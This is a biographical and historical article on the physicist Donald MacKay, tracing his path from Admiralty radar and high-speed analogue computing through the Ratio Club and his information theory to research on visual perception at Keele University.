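# Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987): from wartime radar to brain research at Keele

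## How did a wartime radar physicist come to study the brain?

Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922–1987) was a Scottish physicist who spent most of his career studying how the brain handles information and became a leading evangelical Christian writer on science. He came from Lybster, a fishing village in Caithness, in the far north. He took a BSc at the University of St Andrews in 1943, then went into radar research for the Admiralty, the government department that ran the Royal Navy. In 1946 he moved to King's College London, where he lectured in physics, built computers and wrote a doctoral thesis. He left in 1960 for Keele, in Staffordshire, to take up a new research chair in communication and build a department for the study of the brain. Haas's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)* (1992) and DeLashmutt's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, a short biography for the Gifford Lectures, date his retirement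 to 1982, while Keele University's *Trees planted in memoriam* gives 1983. He continued his research with his wife Valerie, a former physics student of his, until he died.

MacKay's degree, war work and doctorate were all in physics or electronics, and he had no medical or biological training. He came to study the brain through machines, the first of which were for aiming guns.

### Radar and gun-directors

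Most accounts say only that MacKay worked for the Admiralty. Care (2008), in *From analogy-making to modelling*, a thesis on the history of analogue computing, places him at the Admiralty Signals Establishment, citing his obituary in *The Times*. In 1944 the establishment was based at Lythe Hill House, according to the Naval Review's *Dr David Kiely*, a life of another young scientist who joined it that year.

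In his Gifford Lectures of 1986, MacKay recalled designing artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors during the war, and working out how electronic circuits could simulate events in the outside world so as to guide ships, aircraft and missiles towards a goal. Husbands and Holland reprint the passage in *The Ratio Club*.

A gun-director is the apparatus that works out where a ship's guns should point and turns them accordingly. It needs a sense organ, such as a radar set, to supply the target's range and bearing. It also needs feedback, which means using the result of one action to correct the next. The apparatus compares the barrel's direction with the direction required, drives the gun to reduce the difference, and compares again. But a gun that points at the target's present position will miss, because the shell takes time to arrive. If an aircraft crosses at 100 metres a second and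 the shell needs ten seconds, the gun has to point a kilometre ahead. A circuit in the director must therefore model the aircraft's movement in advance, and in this sense MacKay's circuits simulated the outside world.

He also remembered working on "the theory of information" during the war, but the subject took shape under that name only after 1945. In *Donald MacKay – List of Publications*, which he drew up in the 1960s, he left out his Admiralty reports, remarking that they "dealt entirely with electronics". His first published paper, in 1946, was about a pulse generator for synchronised transmitters. He had probably begun to think about information in those years without yet writing about it.

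### Analogue computing at King's

Care traces MacKay's interest in computing circuits to their use in gun-directors, which were analogue. An analogue computer solves a problem using continuous physical quantities, such as voltages or the rotation of a shaft, that obey the same equations as the problem. In 1949, for example, the economist Bill Phillips demonstrated a machine at the London School of Economics that used flowing water to represent the flow of money. A digital computer instead works step by step on discrete symbols, such as binary digits, and nothing inside it has to behave like the thing it calculates.

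A small example shows how a circuit can solve an equation. Take

dy/dt = −2y

which says that a quantity y falls at a rate equal to twice its present size. The main component needed is an integrator, a circuit whose output voltage changes at a rate set by its input voltage. Let the output stand for y. The input must then equal dy/dt, because that is what an integrator does. Now take the output, double it, reverse its sign and connect it back to the input. The wiring forces the input to equal −2y, so the voltage has no way of changing except the way the equation prescribes. Charge the integrator to 10 volts and release it. The voltage starts to fall at 20 volts a second; by the time it has reached 5 volts it is falling at 10 volts a second, and so the curve flattens. The exact solution is y = 10e^(−2t), which after half a second gives 10/e, or about 3.7 volts, 37% of the starting value. An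 oscilloscope connected to the output draws the whole curve.

A digital computer would reach the same answer by arithmetic. With steps of a tenth of a second, each step subtracts 20% of what is left, and after five steps the machine has 33% of the starting value instead of 37%. Steps of a hundredth of a second give 36.4%, but require ten times as much arithmetic. The analogue circuit doesn't work in steps, but its accuracy depends on how well its components match the numbers they represent.

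Real problems in physics also require a machine to multiply two changing quantities and to handle curves that have no simple formula. MacKay's early papers at King's dealt with these needs. In 1947 he published a high-speed function generator in *Nature*. As Care describes it, a light source and a card mask put the shape of the desired curve on the face of a cathode-ray tube, and a circuit converted the light into a voltage. D. J. Mynall, at the British Thomson-Houston Company, also came up with the idea. In 1949 MacKay and a fellow research student, E. M. Deeley, published a method for multiplying and dividing.

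A later multiplier relied on a piece of school algebra:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

Adding and subtracting voltages is easy, so anyone who can build a circuit that squares a voltage can also build one that multiplies two voltages. The product is a quarter of the difference between the square of their sum and the square of their difference. For 3 and 5, this is a quarter of 64 − 4, which is 15. MacKay (1955), in *High-speed electronic-analogue computing techniques*, reported a multiplier of this type that still worked with negligible delay on signals oscillating 50,000 times a second.

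These components went into a complete computer, the subject of his thesis, *The Application of Electronic Principles to the Solution of Differential Equations in Physics*. In his own list, MacKay dated the thesis to 1950, and the University of London awarded the doctorate in 1951. The machine produced between 1,500 and 25,000 solutions a second. Most analogue computers of the time ran through a problem once, slowly and fairly accurately. MacKay's gave up some accuracy to repeat the run rapidly. Its speed came from the choice of components. If the circuit for dy/dt = −2y has electrical values that make the voltage fall to 37% in five microseconds instead of half a second, it produces the same curve 100,000 times faster, and the machine can then reset itself and start again.

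MacKay's machine could run an equation 25,000 times a second, and this speed was useful because each run could be different. Many problems fix a condition at the far end, as when a gunner knows where the shell must land and needs to find the elevation that will put it there. The usual way to solve such a problem is to guess, run the equation, see how far out the result is and guess again. A machine that took a minute for each run would need more than seventeen days to make the 25,000 guesses that MacKay's could make in a second. He devised methods for changing the coefficients electronically between runs, so that the search could continue without an operator. An operator could also vary a quantity by hand and watch the whole family of solutions shift on the screen, and MacKay built displays for this that showed results in three and even four dimensions. He estimated that such displays, combined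 with electronic programming, could raise the information capacity of an analogue computer a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. The estimate applied to problems that call for a systematic search, and the extra speed helped little with a single equation whose starting values were known.

Very few people were building such machines. MacKay's student Michael Fisher, who began his doctorate in 1953, could name only two earlier high-speed computers, MacKay's own and one by A. B. Macnee in the United States. Another student, G. D. Bergman, improved the function generator and the memory, and by 1957 a group at the University of Birmingham had built a machine that drew on the work at King's. Fisher applied the technique to theoretical physics and later became a professor at King's. In 1962 he and MacKay combined their theses in a book, *Analogue Computing at Ultra-High Speed*. MacKay had then been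 at Keele for two years. Care finds that by this time university research had largely moved from inventing analogue computers to using them as ordinary tools.

### Neither digital nor analogue

While MacKay was working on his thesis, the first digital computers were making headlines as "electronic brains". In the Gifford recollection he said that "as an analogue computer man" he felt sure the brain was not a digital computer. He did not think it was a conventional analogue computer either. He wondered what kind of system it was, and whether the sort of analysis engineers applied to automatic machines could help to find out. He called this the start of his "slippery slope into brain research".

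The puzzle was reasonable, because a nerve cell either fires or does not, which looks digital, but the timing and frequency of its impulses vary continuously, which looks analogue. The passage states MacKay's conviction without arguing for it, and he may have tidied up his reasons over forty years, but what he wrote at the time agrees with it. In a 1951 paper he complained that comparing the calculating machines of the day with human brains "appears to have little merit" and had obscured the more interesting question of how far an artefact could in principle behave like a mind. In May 1949 he had also circulated a note on combining analogue and digital techniques in a single machine, so he was not simply taking the analogue side.

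### The Ratio Club

MacKay, a physicist with a question about the brain, needed to meet people who studied it. In the summer of 1949, John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, was looking for physicists to join a dining club. The club would discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in a book the year before. Bates proposed it in a letter of 27 July to Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain in Bristol. He wanted people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and his list of candidates included "Mackay – computing machines". He planned to provide a simple meal and a blackboard, and to charge five shillings, excluding drinks.

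Bates also barred professors, and any member who became one was supposed to resign. British science was strongly hierarchical, and Bates thought nobody would argue freely in front of a head of department. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby later proposed the anatomist J. Z. Young for membership. Donald Sholl, who worked in Young's department, wrote to Bates in protest, and Young stayed a guest.

MacKay helped to put the club together. Husbands and Holland show from the surviving letters that he introduced Bates to John Westcott, a control engineer at Imperial College who had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and suggested Victor Little, a physicist at Bedford College. On 1 September he sent Bates a list of possible names. The club might honour Babbage, Leibniz, Boole or Maxwell, take the Greek letter beta, a familiar symbol in feedback theory,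 or call itself the MR Club, for *machina ratiocinatrix*, a Latin phrase for a reasoning machine that Wiener had used. Bates preferred the Potter Club, after a boy said to have automated the valves of an early steam engine. After the first meeting Albert Uttley, who worked on computers at the government's radar establishment in Malvern, took the root of *ratiocinatrix* and proposed *ratio*, which covers both computation and the faculty of reasoning.

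In a letter to the psychologist W. E. Hick that August, Bates boasted of two "particularly rare birds", MacKay and Westcott, who he wrongly said had both spent a year of the war in Wiener's laboratory. Westcott's year there came after the war, and MacKay had not been there. MacKay spent the war with the Admiralty, and Haas dates his first visit to the United States to 1951.

The club first met on 14 September 1949, in a basement room at the National Hospital. The guest speaker was Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist and a founder of cybernetics, whose talk disappointed most of those present. The club started with seventeen members and eventually had twenty-one. The members included Ashby, whose Homeostat was a machine that rearranged its own connections until it became stable; Walter, who built small wheeled robots that found their own way to a charging station; Horace Barlow,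 then a research student and later a major figure in the science of vision; and the mathematician Alan Turing, who joined after the first meeting.

At the first few meetings, members introduced their own work in an order that Bates drew from a table of random numbers. MacKay spoke on 18 October 1949. According to Westcott's notebook, he argued that no single number could adequately define information, an idea he later developed into a theory of his own. On 19 January 1950 he spoke to a room of physiologists on why the scene does not seem to jump each time the eyes move, under the title "Why is the Visual World Stable?" This was little more than four months after the first meeting, and he did not yet have his doctorate. He was still publishing on the problem in 1973. At later meetings he opened discussions on meaning in information theory and on the perils of self-awareness in machines.

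MacKay liked to steer the talk towards philosophy, and Philip Woodward, one of the club's mathematicians, remembered that it was wise to keep him off the subject of Wittgenstein. This habit led to a second error. Haas writes that Turing noted the presence at the club of "the philosophical physicist, D. MacKay". Husbands and Holland trace the phrase to Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing, so it is not evidence of what Turing thought of MacKay.

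How much the club changed MacKay is hard to measure, because nobody kept detailed records of the discussions and historians have had to rely on letters, notebooks and interviews. Williams (2024), in the thesis *A serendipity of mavericks*, presents the club as a crucial but little-known episode of post-war British history. Husbands and Holland conclude that its biologists "appear" to have played an important part in turning MacKay from a physicist into a neuropsychologist. His publications fit that conclusion. Up to 1949 they all concern electronics or computing. In 1952 he and McCulloch, the speaker from the first meeting, published a paper on the information capacity of a link between nerve cells, and in 1953 he published an experiment on how people see patterns that flicker at the frequency of the brain's alpha rhythm. But the club was not the only influence. MacKay spent time in 1951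 visiting American departments of neurophysiology on a Rockefeller fellowship, and by his own account the question about the brain had come to him during his doctoral work. The club probably did more to give him colleagues and problems than to start his interest.

By the end of 1951, at least half the members were missing from each meeting. Most of the absentees lived outside London, and one had to use up his annual leave to attend. The members settled on six or seven meetings a year, two of them outside London, with an earlier start to make room for two papers, and the club continued for several more years. According to Husbands and Holland, careers and families eventually left the members less time, and cybernetics lost some of its excitement as it became respectable. They treat the meeting of September 1955 as the last regular one. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of John A.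 V. Bates* (Powell and Harper, 1995) lists a further meeting on 19 January 1956, for which the papers survive in an envelope of MacKay's own club records. On 27 November 1958, Bates called the members together after a conference on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Nine came, including MacKay, and they decided to end the club.

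## What did he add to information theory and the debate about thinking machines?

In October 1949, MacKay told the Ratio Club that no single number could define information. The leading candidate was a measure that Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories in the United States, had published in 1948 as part of a theory of how to send messages over telephone lines and radio links. Shannon's measure counts how far a message narrows a set of possible messages. If a sender chooses one of eight equally likely messages, the receiver could identify it with three yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the list, from eight to four, then two, then one. The message therefore carries three binary digits, or bits.

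When some messages are likelier than others, Shannon's formula takes an average:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each message, and the sum runs over all of them. Eight equally likely messages again give 3 bits. If one message comes up half the time and the other seven split the rest equally, the average drops to about 2.4 bits, because the receiver can often guess right.

Shannon's formula does not depend on what a message is about. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, a history of the British side of the subject, points out that "XVXWY" scores higher than "HELLO" if letters occur as often as they do in English. Shannon left meaning out deliberately, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone line has to carry a marriage proposal and a grocery order equally well, so its designer needs to know how varied the signals are, not what they mean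 to the callers. This restriction helped Shannon prove that, up to a certain rate, suitable coding can make errors on a noisy line as rare as desired.

### Three measures of information

MacKay came to information theory through laboratory measurement, which he said had seemed to him "ultimately a matter of compromise" between uncertainties, since reducing one increases another. For example, the pitch of a musical note is the rate at which the air vibrates, and a listener needs time to register that rate, so a shorter note has a less definite pitch. Similarly, an instrument that measures the time of an event precisely cannot also measure its frequency precisely.

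Dennis Gabor, a Hungarian-born physicist who later won the Nobel Prize for inventing holography, had turned this trade-off into a unit in 1946. He pictured a signal as covering an area, its range of frequencies multiplied by its duration, and divided the area into cells of one half:

Δf × Δt = ½

Each cell, which he called a logon, holds one independent value. A signal with a bandwidth of 100 Hz that lasts one second covers an area of 100, and so has about 200 independent values. Those 200 numbers are enough to redraw the signal. If an experimenter recorded 300, the extra hundred could be calculated from the others. MacKay called this count of independent values structural information. It depends on the apparatus and the time available, and an experimenter can work it out before taking any readings.

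The count doesn't measure how reliable each of the 200 values is. To measure reliability, MacKay drew on the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1934 had measured the information in an observation by the reciprocal of its variance, the average squared error. If one reading of a length has a variance of 4 square millimetres, its information is ¼. The average of four such independent readings has a variance of 1, so its information is 1, four times as much, although the typical error has only halved, from 2 millimetres to 1. MacKay called this metrical information and named its unit the metron. He called Shannon's measure selective information, because it concerns the selection of one message from a set.

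One of the three measures of information can change while the others stay the same. Suppose each of the 200 values in the one-second signal can take any of eight equally likely levels, whatever the other values are. The signal then carries 3 bits per value, or 600 in all. If sender and receiver have instead agreed on just two equally likely waveforms, either one carries only 1 bit, though it still has 200 independent values. If an engineer makes the line quieter, each value becomes more exact and the metrical information rises. The structural count stays at 200, and a receiver who could already tell the two waveforms apart still gets 1 bit. MacKay's objection therefore holds for anyone who wants to describe a measurement, but not against Shannon, who had set out only to measure what a channel must carry.

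MacKay published his first paper on information theory, "Quantal Aspects of Scientific Information", in 1950, in the same volume of the *Philosophical Magazine* as Shannon's paper on chess-playing machines. That September he contributed three papers to a symposium on information theory in London. The following year, a Rockefeller Fellowship took him to the United States, where he contributed two papers to the eighth Macy conference on cybernetics, one of ten that a New York foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. One of his two papers, "The Nomenclature of Information Theory", contains a glossary and an index of terms.

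The subject needed a glossary. The engineer Colin Cherry, who organised the London symposia, complained that "information theory" meant a broad study of scientific method in Britain but only communication theory elsewhere. Warren McCulloch, who had addressed the Ratio Club's first meeting, called the British group the "English School". Anta thinks an interest in measurement set the group apart from Shannon's followers, and argues that Shannon's theory eclipsed MacKay's, which scientists forgot until it appeared in MacKay's 1969 book *Information, Mechanism and Meaning*. But the book collected work that was already in print. MacKay had been publishing the theory for nearly twenty years, and in 1958 he applied the structural measure to optical instruments.

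### Meaning and readiness

MacKay also wanted information theory to account for meaning, which Shannon had left out. He believed that the theory had a "natural, precise and objectively definable place" for it, and he looked for that place in the person who receives the message. At any moment people are prepared to do certain things if certain circumstances arise. MacKay called this their conditional readiness, and he explained the meaning of a message by the message's effect on that readiness.

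Suppose a radio announcer says at ten in the evening that the 8.15 train, which Anna takes to work, will not run the next day. Before the announcement, there was perhaps a 95% chance that she would walk to the station in the morning and a 5% chance that she would catch the bus. Afterwards the chances are 2% and 98%. She does nothing about it that evening, and may never do so if she wakes up ill, but what she would do has changed. Her neighbour Ben had read a notice at the station that afternoon and already decided to take the bus, so the announcement leaves his chances at 2% and 98%.

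The sentence changed Anna's readiness but not Ben's, and Ben still understood it, so its meaning cannot simply be the amount of change it causes. In the 1969 book, MacKay defined the meaning of a message as its selective function on the range of the recipient's possible states of readiness. The sentence selects the same state for both neighbours, being prepared for a morning without the 8.15, even though Ben is already in that state and Anna has to move into it. This definition applies Shannon's idea of selection among messages to the states of the hearer.

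MacKay's analysis of meaning helped explain why one sentence can matter so much more to one person than to another, which measuring information in bits cannot do. It also let an observer investigate meaning, at least in part, by arranging the circumstances and watching what the hearer does. MacKay later extended the analysis to questions and commands, which a theory that treats meaning as the description of facts does not easily cover.

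Meaning, as MacKay defined it, can't be measured the way selective information can. An engineer can estimate the selective information in telegraph traffic by counting how often each symbol occurs, but nobody can list everything Anna would do in every circumstance, and testing her in one may change how she would behave in the next. MacKay also had a geometrical version, which Anta describes, in which an arrow represents a description and its direction represents the meaning. Two meanings could then be close or far apart, but only after someone had chosen the axes, and there is no obvious way to choose them for ordinary conversation. MacKay's account was more useful for thinking about communication than for calculating anything about it, and it produced no counterpart to Shannon's theorem about noisy channels.

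### A machine that learns to choose its words

MacKay first applied the idea of readiness to a machine, whose readiness is easier to inspect than a person's. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, he asked how far an artificial organism could in principle match human activity, especially the kinds that lead people to credit one another with minds. He read the paper to a group of philosophers of science on 13 November 1950, a few weeks after Turing's paper on machine intelligence came out in *Mind*, and published it the next year.

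MacKay proposed a mechanism that worked by probabilities. The meaning of an incoming signal to this machine was a "probability-spectrum" over its possible responses, which gave the probability of each one. Some of those responses would be internal and would change the machine's own representation of the world.

MacKay explained the design more plainly in *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), a talk he gave in November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a London society that discussed science and philosophy in relation to Christianity. He began with feedback, which lets a thermostat or a guided missile behave as if it had a goal. A machine can also reason if its designer codes facts as strings of yes-or-no answers, as in twenty questions, and lets it do arithmetic on the strings. But two identical machines of this kind, given identical information, will always do the same thing, which MacKay thought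 made them less like people.

One remedy, which MacKay had suggested in a Christian magazine in 1949 and Turing in 1950, was to add a little randomness to an orderly machine. MacKay preferred to start with a random machine and teach it order. He asked his audience to imagine a typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word. Punched at random, the keys produce nonsense. The machine then adjusts the chances of each key according to the words it has just printed. After "eaten my", for example, it should favour words for food. If 100 of the 5,000 words name foods, a random punch will hit one of them 2% of the time. If each of those words is given 200 times its former weight, the figure rises to about 80%. The output is still unpredictable, but it makes sense more often.

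MacKay admitted that supplying all the weights by hand would be a "prodigious" labour. A vocabulary of 5,000 words yields 25 million possible pairs, and each pair would need 5,000 weights, one for each possible next word. He therefore wanted the machine to find the weights itself, by a process he compared to natural selection. Someone could sit beside it, as one would with a child, and signal whether each sequence made sense. Those that did would become more likely, and the others would die out. In principle, he added, the machine could extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text. If it also received information from outside, it could learn to produce statements that were relevant as well as meaningful.

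This was a design on paper, and MacKay's claim was about what was possible in principle. He used words only as an illustration, and thought it would be much simpler to organise the machine's activity around a smaller set of basic symbols. He also called a machine comparable to the human brain, with its 10 billion or so elements, quite impracticable.

### Recognising and forming concepts

In the 1950 paper, MacKay went beyond language and asked how a machine could form a concept. He distinguished between receiving a signal and recognising it, which in his account requires the machine to respond by producing an internal copy. For example, a device can trace a triangle by moving straight, turning, and repeating this until it has closed the figure after three sides. The same routine works for large, small or leaning triangles, so it captures what all triangles have in common and can serve as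 the machine's name for them. MacKay suggested that, by keeping the patterns of response that proved successful, such a machine could discover regularities its designer had never thought of. It could then frame hypotheses by treating its own acts of abstraction as material for further abstraction.

He developed the idea in "The Epistemological Problem for Automata", a chapter in *Automata Studies* (1956), which Shannon edited with the American computer scientist John McCarthy. The problem was how an automaton could come to know its world in its own terms. An automaton that compares each input with a stock of templates can recognise only what the templates provide for. MacKay favoured one that tries to match the input by an activity of its own, adjusting that activity until it fits. The successful response acts as the symbol for what the automaton has perceived. This made perception a kind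 of goal-seeking, like that of his wartime gun-directors, except that the automaton steered an internal model.

### Could a machine pass every test?

MacKay concluded that a suitable artefact could meet any test for mental attributes that anyone could specify. A critic who says that a machine could never do some particular thing must explain what would count as doing it. Once the explanation is exact, engineers have in effect a specification to build to, because, as MacKay told the Victoria Institute, "to specify exactly a behavioural test amounts in principle to specifying a mechanism." If the critic cannot be exact, the obstacle lies in our understanding of human beings, not in the limits of machinery. MacKay thought that people might never understand themselves well enough to list everything an artificial person would lack, so he gave the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether one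 could be fully human.

MacKay's argument moves too quickly from a test to a mechanism that could pass it. An examiner can set a test without knowing how to build something that would pass, and Turing had proved in 1936 that some exactly stated tasks are beyond any computing machine. As far as anyone knows, those tasks are beyond people too, so the proof does not refute a narrower claim limited to tests that people can pass. But that claim assumes that a mechanism can do whatever a person can be shown to do, which MacKay's opponents denied. His argument is stronger as a challenge to them to say what they think a mechanism lacks.

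Several people responded to MacKay's challenge, either at the institute or in writing afterwards. H. Martyn Cundy thought the conclusion self-evident and unimportant, since an inventor could record everything that reached a person's senses in a lifetime and play it back. MacKay replied that human behaviour includes conversation, and that a machine playing back recordings might answer a different question from the one Cundy asked. Oliver Barclay objected that randomness gives a machine freedom from logic, which is only the negative side of free will. MacKay agreed that nothing in the machine's behaviour could compel anyone to credit it with free will, but said the same was true of other people.

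Gordon Barnes imagined a series of machines running from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat, or even a cork bobbing on water. He argued that MacKay must either grant all of them some kind of mind or say where in the series mind begins. MacKay answered that people can tell a beard from a bare chin without knowing at which hair a beard begins. This undermines the demand for a sharp boundary, but it does not settle whether the artefact has a mind, because nobody in the discussion had a mark of a mind as widely agreed as the meaning of "beard". Barnes had also asked whether people who knew that the artefact was made of valves and wires would intuitively believe there was someone there. MacKay accepted that people do not deduce one another's experience by logic, but saw no reason why the materials of a body should count as evidence.

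MacKay called the gap between behaving in every way as if conscious and being conscious "deductively unbridgeable", so he did not claim that passing the tests would prove a machine conscious. He warned that anyone who devised a test to keep the machine out might, in everyone else's eyes, fail it too. He also thought that the usual joke about wireless valves falling in love missed the point. We say that a person, not a mass of nerve cells, falls in love, so any fair comparison would be with the personality that the valves supported. As a Christian, he saw no objection to a personality with a body of copper, and he recommended "reverent agnosticism".

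Pirenne (1951) continued the debate in *Mind-like behaviour in artefacts and the concept of mind*, a three-page paper in the journal that had published MacKay's article, and MacKay returned to the subject there in a two-page note in 1953. He had also given a talk to the Ratio Club in 1952 called "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines". Only the title seems to survive, and it does not show what the perils were. Haas lists two later papers on machines, people and society, "Machines and Societies" (1963) and "Information Technology and the Manipulability of Man" (1969).

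## What did he build and discover at Keele?

MacKay came to the University College of North Staffordshire (later Keele University) in 1960 as Granada Research Professor of Communication. According to Haas, MacKay's department was meant to bring together physiologists, experimental psychologists, physicists and computer scientists to work out how the brain handles information in vision, hearing and touch. The model may have been the Ratio Club, where MacKay had seen such a mix of disciplines work together. His 1961 inaugural lecture was titled "The Science of Communication: A Bridge between Disciplines".

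### The department

Most accounts use the name Department of Communication and Neuroscience for the whole of MacKay's time, but "and Neuroscience" was probably added in the late 1970s or very early 1980s. *A Comparison of the Effects of Active and Passive Image-Displacements* (Judge, 1976), a doctoral thesis written under MacKay's guidance, still has "Department of Communication" on its title page, dated September 1976. The longer name appears in *The Two Faiths Tied Together*, a Christianity Today interview that followed MacKay's 1980 book *Brains, Machines and Persons*.

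The staff included J. P. Wilson, who had written a London thesis in 1960 on illusions that MacKay was studying, and D. A. Jeffreys, who had worked with MacKay on a magnetic-tape system for averaging signals. D. Regan and D. P. Andrews supervised research on vision, and Peter Hammond studied the visual cortex of cats. Two technicians, H. Johnson and M. Felthouse, built apparatus to MacKay's designs. Judge thanks two of MacKay's children, Eleanor and Robert, for "heroic performances" as subjects in experiments that used ping-pong balls to make the visual field almost uniform. A Canadian visitor remembered a soundproof chamber for work on hearing, but MacKay's own published experiments were nearly all on vision.

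He also had a base in the United States at the Neurosciences Research Program at MIT. Led by the biologist Francis O. Schmitt, it brought together leading people from different sciences to teach one another about the brain. It elected MacKay an Associate in the mid-1960s, and he stayed closely involved for two decades. He organised a series of its "Whither" meetings, at Keele in the mid-1960s and in London in 1970.

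The department continued after MacKay retired in the early 1980s, and around 2000 Keele researchers were publishing from a MacKay Institute of Communication and Neuroscience.

### Still patterns that seem to move

MacKay had begun his best-known visual experiments in London. In October and November 1957 and February 1958 he published three notes in *Nature* on the effects of looking at regular patterns, such as black rays meeting at a point or a set of concentric circles. Anyone who stares at the rays for a while and then looks at a blank surface sees an after-image that streams round the centre. Circles produce streaming towards the centre or away from it. With any such pattern, the motion runs at right angles to the lines. *An Investigation of the Omega Effect*, a Keele thesis (Chamberlain, 1965), describes the motion as compelling and sometimes violent.

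MacKay called these "complementary after-images", because their direction depended on the geometry of the pattern. He had rediscovered the streaming. *Long-range twinkle induction* traces it to a mention by the Czech physiologist Purkinje in 1823 and a study by Dvorak in 1870. But MacKay devised several new patterns for producing it, and *Art as Visual Research*, an article on op art, calls the radial one "MacKay rays". He also suggested that a similar mechanism might explain several old illusions in which a regular figure looks distorted against a background of rays or circles.

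Wilson then looked for the simplest pattern that would work. He alternated a black disc with a plain white field and found a rudimentary form of the effect at the disc's single edge, strongest at 15 to 25 cycles a second. The repetition in MacKay's patterns therefore strengthened the effect but was not essential to it. M. A. Georgeson proposed in 1976 that the effect occurs because the visual system has separate channels for pattern and movement, which oppose each other. MacKay and MacKay (1976) challenged this explanation in *Antagonism between visual channels for pattern and movement?*

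Two weeks after the third note on patterns, MacKay published another in *Nature* on a scene lit by a stroboscope. Most objects are visible only during the flashes, but one that gives off its own light, such as a lamp, is visible all the time. When the image moves across the eye, the lamp can seem to slide away from the things around it, although their images shift together. A single correction applied to the whole image could not produce that result, since it would affect the lamp and its surroundings equally.

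*The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift* treats the experiment as an early study of what researchers now call the flash-lag effect, which Metzger had discovered before MacKay. When a moving object is level with a stationary flash, most people see the object ahead of the flash. The effect attracted little attention until decades later, when Nijhawan proposed that the brain corrects for its own delays. If signals take a tenth of a second to arrive, an object moving at a metre a second has gone another 10 centimetres by then. In his account, the brain estimates the new position from the object's speed, but can't do this for a flash that appears without warning. Later experimenters have challenged this explanation.

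### Visual noise

A regular pattern is highly redundant because anyone who has seen part of it can predict the rest. At Keele, MacKay tried unpredictable displays, in which specks appear and disappear at random, like the static on a television tuned to no station. "The Visual Effects of Non-redundant Stimulation" (1961) and "Visual Noise as a Tool of Research" (1965) concern these displays.

On their own, the specks seem to jostle in every direction. When MacKay placed a transparent sheet printed with one of his patterns in front of the specks, observers saw them stream at right angles to the lines. The specks were as random as before, so the order had to come from the observer's visual system. The streaming was useful in the laboratory because it continues for as long as someone looks at the noise, whereas a complementary after-image soon fades. MacKay and Wilson both argued that one mechanism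 produces both effects.

MacKay also found that noise could appear to rotate. He cut a ring-shaped opening in a card and held it in front of the screen. After a second or two, the specks in the ring seemed to circulate, usually in both directions at once, like people walking both ways along a pavement. Observers could speed the specks up by following them with their eyes, but beyond a certain point the specks lagged behind. MacKay called this the omega effect. In his preliminary tests, the speed did not depend on the statistics of the noise or the ring's angular size. He therefore suspected a natural rhythm in the visual system, perhaps something like the brain's alpha rhythm, although the two showed little or no correlation.

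Chamberlain tested more than a hundred people and confirmed that most properties of the noise made no difference. But the time for one rotation varied with the diameter of the ring, the width of its channel and the observer's distance from it, which counts against a single fixed rhythm. He suggested that the effect depends partly on interactions over longer distances than the retina normally allows, which would place some of the cause in the brain. Three series of experiments failed to find a physiological sign of such interactions.

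### Why does the world look still?

People make about three rapid eye movements, or saccades, every second. A saccade of 5 degrees takes just under 30 milliseconds, during which the image of the room sweeps across the retina. A camera swung in this way would record a smear and then a different view. *Interaction between Eye Movements and Vision Perception during Saccades* (2014) separates the problem of why people do not see the sweep from the problem of how the brain makes one steady scene out of successive views.

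Many researchers in the 1960s thought the brain reduced visual sensitivity during each saccade. Volkmann had shown in 1962 that a very brief flash had to be about three times as bright to be seen during a saccade as when the eye was still. In 1968 she and her colleagues found that this loss of sensitivity began up to 50 milliseconds before the eye moved, which seemed to prove that the brain sent a suppressing signal in advance.

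MacKay tested this in 1970 by keeping the eye still and moving the image. A sudden shift of the outer part of the scene also made a test flash harder to see, even when the flash preceded the shift by up to 40 milliseconds. The brain had given no command to move the eye, so the fact that a flash is harder to see just before an eye movement does not prove that the brain suppresses vision in advance. A faint flash takes time to process, and a strong signal that arrives soon afterwards can interfere with it. As Judge says, the earlier experimenters had overlooked that every saccade in a patterned scene also moves the image.

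Judge measured how much of the loss MacKay's effect could explain. He compared saccades of 6 degrees with closely matched movements of the scene. During a saccade, a flash had to be about 3.2 times as bright as normal to be visible, and Judge could attribute a factor of at most 1.6 to the saccade itself rather than to the moving image. Even that might have come from mechanical strain on the retina or small differences between the two conditions. MacAskill (2003) credits Campbell and Wurtz with showing conclusively in 1978 that the clear views before and after a saccade mask the blur between them. In a dim room with only a few small lights, little masks the blur, so the lights leave visible streaks.

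It is harder to explain why the scene looks steady when the eyes move. The usual explanation, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, is that the brain cancels the movement of the image. When the brain signals the eyes to turn 10 degrees to the right, it keeps a copy of the signal. The image shifts by the equivalent of 10 degrees to the left, and the brain adds the two together and gets zero. If someone pushes the side of the eyeball with a finger, there is no signal to copy, and the world seems to jump.

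*A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts that American and German researchers independently proposed modern versions of this idea in 1950. The Germans, von Holst and Mittelstaedt, turned a fly's head upside down, which reversed the horizontal movement it saw. Once the fly began to turn, it kept circling. Cancellation explains this neatly, because when the image is reversed, the two signals reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

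In a 1973 handbook chapter, "Visual Stability and Voluntary Eye Movements", MacKay developed the idea that the brain keeps an internal map of its surroundings and assumes that they are stationary until it has evidence that they are not. In his view, the brain therefore has no need to cancel the image shifts caused by eye movements. Moving the eyes is like running a hand over a table. The sensations in the fingertips keep changing, but nobody has to subtract the changes to feel that the table is still, because a stationary table should produce them. Similarly, when the eyes turn 10 degrees, a shift in the image confirms the map. The brain uses its knowledge of the order it sent to the eyes to judge whether the new image is reasonable.

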